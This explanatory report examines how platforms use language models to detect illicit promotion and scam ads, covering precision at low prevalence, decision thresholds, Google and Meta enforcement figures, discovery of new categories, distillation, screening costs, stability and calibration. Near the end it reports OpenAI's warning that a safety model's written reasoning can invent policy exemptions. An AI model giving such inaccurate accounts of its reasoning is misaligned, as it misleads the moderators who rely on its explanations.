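| Prompted Mistral-7B | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.5% | 0.923 | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned Twitter classifier | 83.4% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 0.813 | 10.0% |
| Random forest for search | 73.3% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 0.718 | 25.2% |

Each specialised detector had to classify many items from a platform it was not trained on. If the Twitter classifier caught 99.4% of the illicit tweets, as it did in its developers' test, then its 76% average means it caught only about 53% of the illicit search texts.

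Wu and colleagues stress that they did not adapt the prompted model to either platform. But in their earlier experiments, the demonstrations came from a labelled set drawn equally from Twitter and search. If they used the same set here, Mistral had relevant examples for both halves of the test, and retrieval would usually have picked them.

A platform also knows where each item comes from, so it could send tweets to the Twitter classifier and search texts to the random forest. Wu and colleagues don't report mixed-set results for that setup or for a classifier trained on both sources. In their earlier comparison, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on both reached an F1 of 0.952, though possibly on different test items. The mixed-set results are therefore good evidence that detectors do badly on unfamiliar platforms, but not that prompting is better than fine-tuning.

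### Flags raised by only one detector

Wu and colleagues also looked at tweets that only one of the two detectors had flagged. Of those flagged only by the language model, 61.8% were clearly illicit or borderline, and 38.2% were neither. Of those flagged only by the Twitter classifier, 45.7% were clearly illicit or borderline.

These percentages cover only tweets on which the detectors disagreed, which are probably harder to classify than most, so 38.2% is not the error rate for all of the model's flags. Wu and colleagues don't separate illicit posts from borderline ones or report how many tweets they examined, so it is unclear how many more sellers a platform would catch by adding the language model.

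The 45.7% also means that the language model missed some posts that the older classifier caught. A platform that ran both would catch more posts but have more wrong flags to review. Wu and colleagues recommend using the prompted model to find candidates for human review and training cheaper classifiers on the results.

### Why precision depends on prevalence

A detector can have the same recall and false positive rate on two platforms but very different precision. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

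precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the prompted model's rates on the mixed set, r = 0.935 and f = 0.083, every 100,000 posts would produce:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,750 | 4,150 | 92% |
| 16% | 14,960 | 6,972 | 68% |
| 2.7% | 2,525 | 8,076 | 24% |
| 1% | 935 | 8,217 | 10% |

Researchers judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe. At that prevalence, a platform that removed every flagged post would take down about three harmless posts for each illicit one. To reach 90% precision without losing recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.3%, nearly 30 times lower than its current rate.

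The 68.7% precision on Twitter is much better than 24%. One possible reason is that the tweets included an unusually large share of illicit posts, about 16% if the false positive rate was the same as on the mixed set. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they collected the tweets, so we can't rule this out.

The other possibility is that the model made fewer mistakes on ordinary tweets than on the labelled collections. Wang and colleagues ran their classifier on the whole Twitter stream, and it flagged 2.7% to 4.8% of posts. If the illicit share was in that range here too, the model's false positive rate was only about 1% to 2%. A rate that low is plausible because people built the labelled collections partly by correcting a classifier's mistakes, so the harmless posts in them may look more like illicit promotion than most tweets do.

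In that case, the table understates precision on Twitter, but precision would still be low for rare abuse. With a false positive rate of 1.2% and recall of 92.4%, precision would be about 68% at a prevalence of 2.7%, 44% at 1% and 7% at 0.1%. A new trade may well make up less than 0.1% of posts when it first appears, so even a fairly accurate detector built only for that trade could be wrong in most of its flags.

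### Choosing a threshold

A platform could use the probability that the model gives to "illicit", instead of its one-word answer, and flag only posts above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the platform would make fewer wrong flags but miss more illicit posts.

Suppose a stricter threshold lowered recall from 93.5% to 70% and the false positive rate from 8.3% to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, because Wu and colleagues don't report results at different thresholds. At a prevalence of 2.7%, wrong flags per 100,000 posts would fall from 8,076 to 487, and precision would rise to about 80%. But the detector would miss 635 more illicit posts.

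The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that a post is illicit, m the cost of missing an illicit post and w the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one, flagging is worthwhile when

p × m > (1 − p) × w, or p > w / (w + m)

Meta used a strict threshold, banning advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, according to internal documents described in Reuters reporting collected by the Pulitzer Prizes. If the stated certainty was accurate, the formula implies that this threshold treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster active. When its systems were less certain, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for their ads instead of banning them.

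Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had already flagged. Better detection alone would not have stopped them, because Meta had chosen not to act at that level of suspicion. According to one document, Meta also instructed its advertiser-vetting team not to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. That figure included revenue lost when harmless ads were blocked by mistake. Meta's spokesperson said this was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view of its approach.

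### Counting the posts that a detector misses

Recall is hard to estimate, as it was for the older Twitter classifier, because reviewers have to find the few illicit posts among the many that the detector didn't flag.

In the 2.7% row of the table above, the detector passes about 89,400 posts, of which only 175 are illicit. A random check of 1,000 passed posts would find about two illicit ones on average. It could easily find none, which would put estimated recall at 100%, or four, which would put it at 88%. A platform can get a better estimate by checking more posts, or by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold or that another detector flagged. If it samples unevenly, it has to weight the results so that they represent all the passed posts.

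The recall of 92.4% on Twitter has the same weakness. If 2.7% to 4.8% of the 1,000 tweets checked were illicit, that is only 27 to 48 tweets, and the model missed two to four of them. If it missed two out of 27, the true recall could be as low as about 76%.

### What Google's figures measure

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, published in April 2026, covers enforcement on a much larger scale. Google credits tools built on its language model Gemini with large improvements in detecting bad ads. In *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025*, Mir quotes Keerat Sharma, Google's head of ads safety, explaining that the system uses the advertiser's website and account history as well as the ad's text. We therefore can't tell from these results how well a prompted model would do with the text alone.

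Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, but it doesn't report how many ads advertisers submitted or how many of the blocked ads were harmless. The count rose from 5.1 billion in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean Google caught a larger share of bad ads. Over the same period, the number of ads it restricted instead of blocking fell from 9.1 billion to 4.8 billion. PPC Land, a trade news site, suggests that some ads may have moved from one group to the other.

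The total also includes much more than illicit promotion. Google removed 602 million ads, about 7% of the total, for violations most closely associated with scams. It lists 271 million under gambling and games, 13.1 million under dangerous products or services, and 513,000 under counterfeit goods. All the listed categories add up to about 5.3 billion, and an ad can be counted in more than one, so at least 3 billion ads have no published category.

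Google describes its 99% figure in two ways. In one passage of its report, it says that of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. This is a share of the bad ads Google found, and up to 83 million of those could have run before Google removed them. Elsewhere in the report, Google says it "blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". This appears to be a share of all violating ads, including those Google never found, but Google doesn't estimate how many it missed.

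If the first description is correct, the 99% doesn't measure recall. If another billion bad ads ran and Google never discovered them, it would have caught 8.3 billion out of 9.3 billion, or 89%, but the published figure would still be over 99%. The figure would even rise if Google got worse at finding bad ads that were already running, because fewer late removals would count against it.

The 80% reduction in mistaken suspensions concerns advertiser accounts, not ads. Google compares 2025 with the previous year but doesn't give the number of mistakes in either year or explain how it identified them. Total suspensions fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million, so some of the reduction could come simply from suspending fewer accounts. If Google means that the number of mistakes fell by 80%, the share of suspensions that were mistaken fell by about 69%:

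1 − 0.20 / (24.9 / 39.2) ≈ 0.69

That would be a large improvement, but the remaining error rate depends on the starting rate. The figure also excludes ads that Google wrongly blocked without suspending the account. According to Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads*, some British and American advertisers recently received bulk alerts that Google had disapproved their ads, although they could find no policy breach.

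### Illicit ads that got through

Outside investigators have found many ads that platforms failed to stop. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) describes an investigation by European consumer groups in 13 countries. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they reported 893 ads, mostly for loans, cryptocurrency and investments, that they considered clearly illegal. The platforms responded as follows:

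| Outcome | Meta | TikTok | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads reported | 503 | 360 | 30 |
| Removed after the report | 146 | 79 | 18 |
| Report rejected | 216 | 74 | 7 |
| Report ignored | 90 | 73 | 5 |
| Already gone before review | 51 | 134 | 0 |

The groups found most of the ads by searching the platforms' public ad archives, so the sample can't show what share of all ads was illegal. It is better evidence of how platforms handle reports. BEUC notes that Meta removed almost all the ads reported by "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status under EU law. This suggests that Meta would have removed some of the ads in the rejected reports if a trusted flagger had reported them, unless the trusted flaggers chose clearer cases.

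The small number for Google doesn't mean that fewer bad ads ran there, because the groups had limited resources and could search Google's archive only by advertiser or website, not by the words in an ad. However, an internal Meta review from April 2025, seen by Reuters, concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown* reports that Google answered the complaint by repeating that it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run. That doesn't contradict BEUC's findings, because even if Google's figure did cover all violating ads, 1% of several billion would be tens of millions.

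Other investigations give a better idea of how many people see these ads. vzbv (2025), the German federation of consumer organisations, found that half of the fake online shops it examined had advertised on Google or Meta. It examined 650 shops, according to BEUC, and the five largest advertisers alone had at least 134 million ad views on Google's platforms. A study for the Austrian media regulator KommAustria found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and these had more than a billion views across the EU. About 71% of the ads were for online gambling, so this study is closer to illicit promotion than the others, which mostly concern scams.

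These studies count ads, shops or views, but none reports what share of all bad ads the platforms caught. A platform could stop nearly every bad ad and still show the few it missed to millions of people.

The European Commission has reached a similar conclusion about the scale of the problem. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. Smalley's *European Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission found the ads had received billions of views in the EU. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

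Some scam ads may also be missing from a platform's own count because they don't break its rules. Reuters reports that police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and that Meta's staff found only 23% broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people pretending to represent large technology companies. A detector that followed those policies perfectly would let most of these scams through, and Meta would not count them as misses.

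The most direct way to measure what gets through would be to have reviewers check a random sample of the ads people saw, then report the share that broke the rules. A separate count of scams that the rules don't cover would also help. Google's report has no such figure.

Using a detector to estimate the share of bad ads could produce a figure that is far too high. Meta's spokesperson said the company's internal estimate that 10% of revenue came from scams and banned goods was too high because it included many legitimate ads. Meta did not provide a corrected figure, but such an error is possible. With the rates from the mixed test set, a detector would flag about 9% of ads even if only 1% broke the rules.

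## How does a platform find a new category and build a detector for it?

User reports are an unreliable way to learn about a new trade, because a student looking to hire someone to sit their exam has no reason to report the advertisement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where some users don't report harmful content because they were searching for it. A platform therefore also has to look for new trades in the posts themselves.

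### Naming the activity, then grouping the names

Wu and colleagues used a language model in two steps to find new categories. Mistral-7B first wrote a short name for the illicit activity in each promotional text, such as "luxury-goods-counterfeit". A second call took the complete list of names, grouped those that described the same activity, and gave each group a title and a summary. For example, it should group "exam-impersonation" with "proxy-test-taking".

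The researchers tried two versions of the first prompt. One listed the known categories and let the model propose a new name if none fitted. It produced 197 names, and two of the resulting groups were not on the study's list of categories. The other version listed no categories and produced 2,909 names and eight new groups, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy.

Much of the difference between 197 and 2,909 may come from wording. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a similar exercise with the notes that X's users write to correct misleading posts. A model produced 118 topic labels, including separate ones for medical, health and healthcare misinformation. The researchers merged the 118 labels into 60 and later into 42.

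The eight new groups were new only to the study's list of 12 categories. Usury and software piracy are old offences, and Mistral could name them because they appeared in its pretraining data. Earlier annotators may have noticed some of the eight and put them under "Others", as they did with ghost-writing and private detectives.

Wu and colleagues describe the groups as coherent but don't measure their quality. They don't report how many texts they used, how many fell into each new group, how many of those belonged there, or whether a second run would produce the same eight groups. The second call received only the names, so one misread post could have created a group. In the first prompt, Wu and colleagues also asked the model for the illicit activity in each text, which could have led it to report one even for a harmless advertisement.

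A fair test would treat a known category, such as surrogacy, as undiscovered. Researchers could mix surrogacy posts with other illicit and harmless ones, run the method several times, and count how often most of the surrogacy posts ended up in a separate group. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) instead compares a model's taxonomy of AI harms, built from Reddit posts, with one compiled by experts. The model's taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons development. This kind of comparison can show what a model missed, but it can't confirm that the model's additional categories are real.

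The usual alternative is to cluster the posts' embeddings, which Wu and colleagues rejected because DBSCAN merged different trades. DBSCAN also needs a minimum number of similar posts to start a cluster, and it sets isolated posts aside as noise. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) clustered posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and the share left as noise varied substantially between labels. A new trade with only a few posts could easily be set aside as noise. A language model can name the trade from a single post, so it might pick it up earlier, but someone then has to find that name among thousands of others.

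### Training a model to notice what is missing

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a model to recognise harms outside the list of categories it is given. They used about 87,000 examples of text and images, with the harmful ones sorted into 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones. Each prompt included the list of categories with some randomly removed. The model had to choose the correct category if it was still listed, and otherwise answer that none fitted and suggest a name for the missing one.

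The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and receives a score for each. It earned half a point for correctly deciding whether the category was on the list. A good name earned up to another half point, depending on how similar it was to synonyms that the researchers had written for the missing category. If s is the cosine similarity between the suggested name and the closest synonym, the score for the name was

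name score = (s − 0.7) / (2 × 0.3), or 0 if s is below 0.7

A second formula used the average similarity to all the synonyms, with a lower threshold of 0.6. The model received the higher of the two scores.

Yu and colleagues then tested the model on seven sets of harmful content, removing half the categories from each list. The larger version of ProGuard detected content from the missing categories with an F1 of 57% to 68%, compared with 15% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. These two general models, both now old, tended to assign such content to one of the remaining categories instead. The same tendency could explain why Wu and colleagues found only two new groups when their prompt listed the known categories.

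ProGuard's F1 scores alone don't establish that it can tell new harms from known ones. If half the harmful items belonged to the removed categories, a program that always answered "not on the list" would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. ProGuard did slightly better than that on two of the seven sets and worse on the other five. The real share may not have been half, because some categories are larger than others.

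It was also poor at naming the missing categories. Its average score ranged from 6 to 33 out of 100, depending on the set, and Gemini's ranged from 4 to 36. The scoring method seems reasonable, since human experts agreed with it more than 80% of the time about which of two names was better.

### Confirming the category and writing the rule

Someone still has to read the posts behind a suggested category. A group called "exam fraud" might contain offers to take exams for other people, sell leaked papers and forge certificates, which could need different rules. That person also has to decide whether the platform bans the activity, since neither grouping method can determine that.

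The next step is to write a rule and test it, which can require labelled examples even when the detector runs on a prompt. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's policy experts wrote several prompts for detecting sexual content in advertisements and kept the one that did best on a small labelled set. They then improved it with soft-prompt tuning, which uses more labelled examples to learn a string of numbers that the model processes along with the written prompt.

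At Pinterest, policy specialists label a test set, and the company uses a prompt only if it reaches a minimum score on that set. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on such sets was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 within about 0.5% of theirs. They give only these relative differences, so a reader can't tell how often the model or the reviewers were wrong.

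A platform can respond quickly once someone has recognised the problem. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes adding retrieved examples to a prompt, which lets Google start enforcing against a new kind of violation within days.

### Training a small classifier on the model's labels

A language model with a working rule can label far more posts than people can, and a platform can use those labels to train a smaller, faster classifier. Researchers call the language model the teacher and the classifier the student. Wu and colleagues recommend this approach for illicit promotion but did not test it.

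Some advertisements are offensive only in combination with a search, such as an adult-themed mask shown to someone looking for "halloween costumes". To detect these at Google, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, fine-tuned a Gemini model on human labels, had it label billions of examples, and trained a small student model on Gemini's labels alone. The student works in a system that handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and advertisements a day. In a live test, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older classifier trained only on human labels, without increasing the false positive rate.

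The student also had a different design from the older classifier, so the machine-made labels may not explain the whole improvement. In the live test, another Gemini model, rather than people, judged which pairs were offensive. Kumar and colleagues used a different architecture for this judge than for the teacher to make shared errors less likely. But if the teacher and the judge both failed to flag the same kind of offensive advertisement, the student would keep letting it through and the judge would not count it.

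A classifier trained on labels from language models can sometimes outperform those models. Kath and colleagues describe a study of media bias that combined the votes of three language models to produce 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on expert labels, and 5% to 9% better than the language models on a measure of agreement with the correct answers.

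This is possible when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If it mislabels one exam-sitting advertisement in ten at random, the student can still learn from the other nine. But if 240 out of 1,000 advertisements call the service "study help" and the teacher labels all of them harmless, those labels train the student to let "study help" through, and more labels from the same teacher would make this worse. An error rate of 24% is realistic for a new category, since Mistral missed about that share of surrogacy posts when it had no examples of them.

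Some models also err consistently in one direction. According to Kath and colleagues, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few posts as abusive, while Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. All four are old, but a student model could inherit the same kind of bias from a newer teacher.

If a platform has found only a few real posts, it can ask a language model to write synthetic ones. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model for unseen categories trained entirely on openly available and synthetic data. However, synthetic examples may leave out the features that make real ones recognisable. Kath and colleagues cite studies in which some models refused to write abusive text, and others removed the offensive wording when asked to explain why a post was harmful. An invented drug advertisement might similarly lack the code words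 that real sellers use.

### When the labelling models disagree

Labelling with several models can reduce random mistakes. For ProGuard's training data, Yu and colleagues had three models choose a category for each harmful item and kept the label if at least two agreed, which happened about 93% of the time. In a random check of 300 items, people agreed with more than 90% of the labels. This is good evidence for the common categories, but a category that made up 1% of the data would have had only about three items in the check.

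Discarding the other 7% could remove the posts a platform needs to learn about a new trade. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a similar filter, which drops an item if its three models assign three different categories, even if all of them label it unsafe. One model might label an exam-sitting advertisement "fraud", another "counterfeits" and the third "others", and the student model would then not be trained on it. A platform could instead send such posts to a person, who might notice that they have something in common.

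### Why screening saves money

To avoid running a large language model on every post, a platform can screen everything with a cheap classifier and send on only the suspicious posts. The average cost is then

cost per post = cost of screening + share passed on × cost of the language model

A platform with 100 million posts a day would spend $1 million a day checking them all with a language model that costs 1 cent a post, about what Gemini 3.5 cost with Bluesky's full policy. If it first screened every post for a thousandth of a cent each and sent only 2% to the model, it would spend $21,000 a day, with $1,000 going to screening and $20,000 to the model.

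Real systems send similarly small shares of content to the language model. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system whose first stage filters out 97.5% of videos. It reports that computing costs are 1.5% of the cost of running the language model on every video. The formula gives at least 2.5% if every video costs the same to process, so the two figures probably come from different measurements. Qiao and colleagues started with 400 million advertising images and sent fewer than 0.1% of them to the language model. They also saved money by removing duplicates and applying each verdict to very similar images.

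### What screening does to a new category

A post has to get through both stages to be caught:

share caught = share passed on × share of those that the language model flags

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the effect on three kinds of trade.

| Trade | Passed on by the screen | Flagged by the language model | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| New, but advertised in a familiar style | 30% | 90% | 27% |
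| New, and no more suspicious to the screen than a harmless post | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

In the last case, a perfect language model would still catch only 2% of the posts. OpenAI says the small classifiers in its system have high recall, but that applies only to the subjects they are meant to detect.

TikTok's first stage keeps videos that resemble a stored set of known high-risk videos. Google's first stage selected images that were similar to known violations, scored high on older classifiers, or came from accounts that had broken the rules before. Checking those accounts could catch a known seller of forged certificates who starts offering to take exams for other people, but it would miss a new seller with no record of violations.

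Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their first stage can miss violations. Their offline results can't show how many, because all 50,000 test videos came from those the first stage had forwarded.

The problem can also perpetuate itself. Google's system started each new search from images it had already labelled, so it kept finding more of the same kinds of images. A platform that looks for new categories only among the posts that reach its language model will have the same difficulty, however well the naming method works.

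### Checking posts that the screen ignores

One remedy is to send a random sample of posts to the language model regardless of the screen's result. Pinterest draws such a sample every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. It is more likely to select posts with more views and higher risk scores, but a low score never excludes a post. Pinterest corrects for this uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

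This produces a fair estimate, but it isn't ideal for finding new trades, because existing classifiers will probably give them low risk scores. Dobi and colleagues describe a version that uses only the number of views, which would avoid this problem. In both versions, the model checks each post against a particular policy, so it wouldn't flag exam-sitting until someone had written a rule about it. To find new trades, a platform would also need to have the model name the activity in each sampled post, as Wu and colleagues did.

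Sampling works well only once a trade is fairly common. If one post in 10,000 offers to sit exams, a random sample of 10,000 posts a day would contain one such post on average, and the chance of finding none in a week would be about 0.1%. At 1 cent a post, checking the sample would cost $100 a day. If the trade made up one post in a million, finding one would take 100 days of sampling on average.

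Google also has its teacher model re-score some live traffic to check the student. This can reveal offensive pairs that the student has started to miss, but not pairs that the teacher also misses.

Once a platform confirms a new category, it has to update the screen as well as the language model's prompt. TikTok can update its first-stage screen by adding a few example videos to the stored set. A screen that uses a trained classifier needs new labels and retraining.

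## How stable are the verdicts, and does the model know when it is wrong?

Before a platform acts on unchecked verdicts, it needs to know whether the model would give the same verdicts again, whether other models would agree, and whether the model's confidence is higher when it is right. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A model that labels every post harmless is perfectly consistent, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

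### Repeating and rewording the question

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's output. Majumdar and colleagues set it to 0, which should make a model give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Their results therefore can't show how much verdicts vary at higher settings.

Changing the prompt is a harder test of stability. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely changed their decisions on random Bluesky posts when the policy became more detailed, but almost all of those posts were harmless, so few verdicts were likely to change. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 gave the same label to 82% whether its prompt contained the full policy or typical examples. It called 27 posts safe with the policy but harmful with the examples, and human annotators had judged 22 of those safe.

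Shortening a prompt can help on one task and hurt on another. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev a full and a shortened version of the same rules and past decisions. With the shortened version, Jev's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.6% on sentences judged under Facebook's hate-speech policy but fell from 67.8% to 65.1% on posts from six large Reddit communities.

Verdicts can also depend on the persona that the prompt gives the model. In the 2025 study *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were more sensitive to hate speech against the left when given a left-leaning persona, and to hate speech against the right when given a right-leaning one. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that assigned personality types also changed verdicts. A platform has no reason to give its detector political views, but many prompts open with a role, such as "You are an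 expert content moderator" in the prompt that Majumdar and colleagues used. A platform should test the role along with the rest of the prompt, including the order of any examples, which matters most when there are few of them.

### Agreement between models

Majumdar and colleagues measured how often models chose the same label using Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

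With the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an AC1 of 0.78 on the moderated posts. Because the prompt offered 11 labels, chance agreement as calculated for AC1 cannot exceed 1/11, so the two models must have chosen the same label for about 78% to 80% of the posts. Agreement was higher on the other sets, where more of the posts were harmless.

Disagreements between models matter more when they change whether the platform acts. Qwen 3.5 often chose "porn" where Gemma 4 chose "sexual", but both labels mean that Bluesky should act. They also disagreed about whether some posts were rude or safe, which does affect whether Bluesky acts. For illicit promotion, confusing fraud with counterfeiting would usually be less serious than confusing either with a harmless advertisement.

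The researchers then asked the models which rules supported their verdicts. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. When the two chose the same label, they cited rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82), but when they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. When they disagreed about rudeness, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions. One post about the US government read, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 labeled it safe, citing the protection for political criticism, and Qwen 3.5 labeled it a threat, citing the ban on inciting violence.

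Two of the researchers independently judged each disagreement between two models, choosing either model, both or neither. They agreed only weakly on which decision was better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27. Some disputes were clearer, and the judges preferred Gemma 4's "sexual" to Qwen 3.5's "porn" in 89% of cases. When the choice was between "rude" and "safe", they agreed only 40% of the time. Neither judge was a professional moderator, but these results suggest that even careful readers would disagree about some posts. A better model can't remove that disagreement, although a more precise rule might. Detailed rules brought most pairs of models into closer agreement, while Bluesky's general principles made little difference.

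Models differ more when the prompt doesn't define the offence. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven commercial and frontier systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences about 125 groups. The study deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 with Mistral's.

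That gap doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts differed, because the systems score on different scales. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag sentences scoring above about 0.40, and Mistral's those above about 0.63. But different thresholds can't explain some of the results. Mistral's tool scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02. Companies have since replaced several of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact figures are out of date.

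The cause of such differences is less clear. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compares models on hate speech and attributes the differences to censorship in the models as companies deploy them, not to safety training alone. Whatever the cause, a platform that changes its model may change what it allows, even if its written policy stays the same.

### Confidence and selective automation

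A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(verdict is right | confidence = c) = c

Of 1,000 verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, about 800 should be right. If this holds, a platform can use selective automation, acting on verdicts above a chosen confidence and sending the rest to people. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) already discussed filtering out uncertain answers about hate speech, using models that are now obsolete.

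Selective automation can work even when a model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated, as long as they are higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. If the scores are always too low, the platform can lower its threshold. But if correct and wrong verdicts get the same scores, no threshold can separate them.

Mazzoni and Failla tested this in October 2026 with the models Jev and Laya, which both return a confidence value with each choice. On Bluesky, the models were given five similar labelled posts as examples and classified each post as safe or unsafe. On Reddit, they were given the community's rules and similar past decisions, and either named the broken rule or answered that no rule was broken.

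| Test | Model | All verdicts: share right | Share with confidence of 0.8 or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Bluesky | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Reddit, six large communities | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Reddit, six large communities | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |
| Reddit, full test set | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
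| Reddit, full test set | Laya | 37.1% | 4.4% | 56.0% |

On Bluesky, Jev's confidence was useful for choosing which verdicts to send to human reviewers. The figures imply that only about 67% of its less confident verdicts were right. On the full Reddit test set, almost a third of its confident verdicts were wrong, whereas a well-calibrated model would have been wrong at most 20% of the time at that level of confidence. Laya's confidence was not useful on Bluesky, where its confident verdicts were slightly less accurate than its verdicts overall.

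The Bluesky task was easier in several ways. It had only two possible answers, and a model that always chose "safe" would have been right 70% of the time. About a quarter of the posts came from the Safe set, which contained only harmless posts. Another quarter had been chosen for their similarity to moderated posts, so Jev's five examples probably often included a near match.

The 94% figure also combines posts that Jev flagged with posts that it passed, and overall accuracy is a poor guide when few posts are unsafe. Before removing posts automatically, a platform would need to measure the accuracy of confident flags alone on its own traffic.

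### What past decisions added to written rules

In Mazzoni and Failla's tests, adding similar past decisions to the complete list of rules generally helped Jev but did not reliably help Laya. The table shows the size of the effect, measured as the share of posts for which a model named the right rule or correctly found no violation.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past decisions |
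|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit, full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Past decisions also made Jev's confidence more reliable. In a separate test on the six Reddit communities, when Jev had the rules alone, its average confidence was 12 points higher than its accuracy. With past decisions, the gap fell to 5 points. The share of verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 34% to 47%, and the accuracy of those verdicts rose from 71% to 81%.

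A new kind of abuse has no past decisions, so Jev's results with rules alone are probably a better guide to how it would handle one. The detailed Reddit results support this. For each of the benchmark's 27 groups of rules, Mazzoni and Failla reported how often the training data contained a past violation of the exact rule at issue. In 14 groups, the training data had one for less than a third of the cases, and in 13 of those 14, past decisions added less than 3 points to Jev's accuracy. In the largest group, where the training data covered 70% of the cases, past decisions added 9 points.

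### Confidence when the category is unseen

Neither the Bluesky nor the Reddit result shows whether a model is less confident on an unseen category. Some of the Reddit rules had no past decisions, but Mazzoni and Failla don't report confidence separately for them. Wu and colleagues didn't measure confidence in their withheld-category test.

A model's confidence matters most for new types of abuse. Under selective automation, an advertisement for exam-sitting goes to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is low, and the reviewer may notice the new trade. If the model classifies the advertisement as tutoring with high confidence, the platform lets it through without human review.

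Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem. Suppose 94.3% of a detector's confident verdicts are right, and then a new trade appears that makes up one in 1,000 of them. If the detector gets every one of those posts wrong, its accuracy falls only to 94.2%:

0.999 × 94.3% ≈ 94.2%

Researchers could test this by withholding one category at a time, as Wu and colleagues did, and recording the model's confidence in each post it missed. They would also need to test harmless posts on the same subject, because a model with low confidence on everything unfamiliar would send far too many posts to human reviewers. Sellers change their wording to evade detectors, so a platform would have to repeat the test even for categories it already knows.

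### Can moderators rely on the written reasons?

A written explanation isn't necessarily a better way to spot a mistake than a confidence score. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A moderator could therefore read a convincing explanation based on an exemption that the platform never wrote. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. It did not train the models to produce any particular kind of reasoning, because it considers the reasoning important for understanding how they reach their verdicts.

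A platform can catch some invented rules by requiring exact quotations and having a program search for them in the policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked for exact quotations only after the model had given its verdict, so even a genuine quotation may be a justification the model found afterwards. For the same reason, the different citations from Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are limited evidence of why the models disagreed.

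*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and no system agreed reliably with them. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

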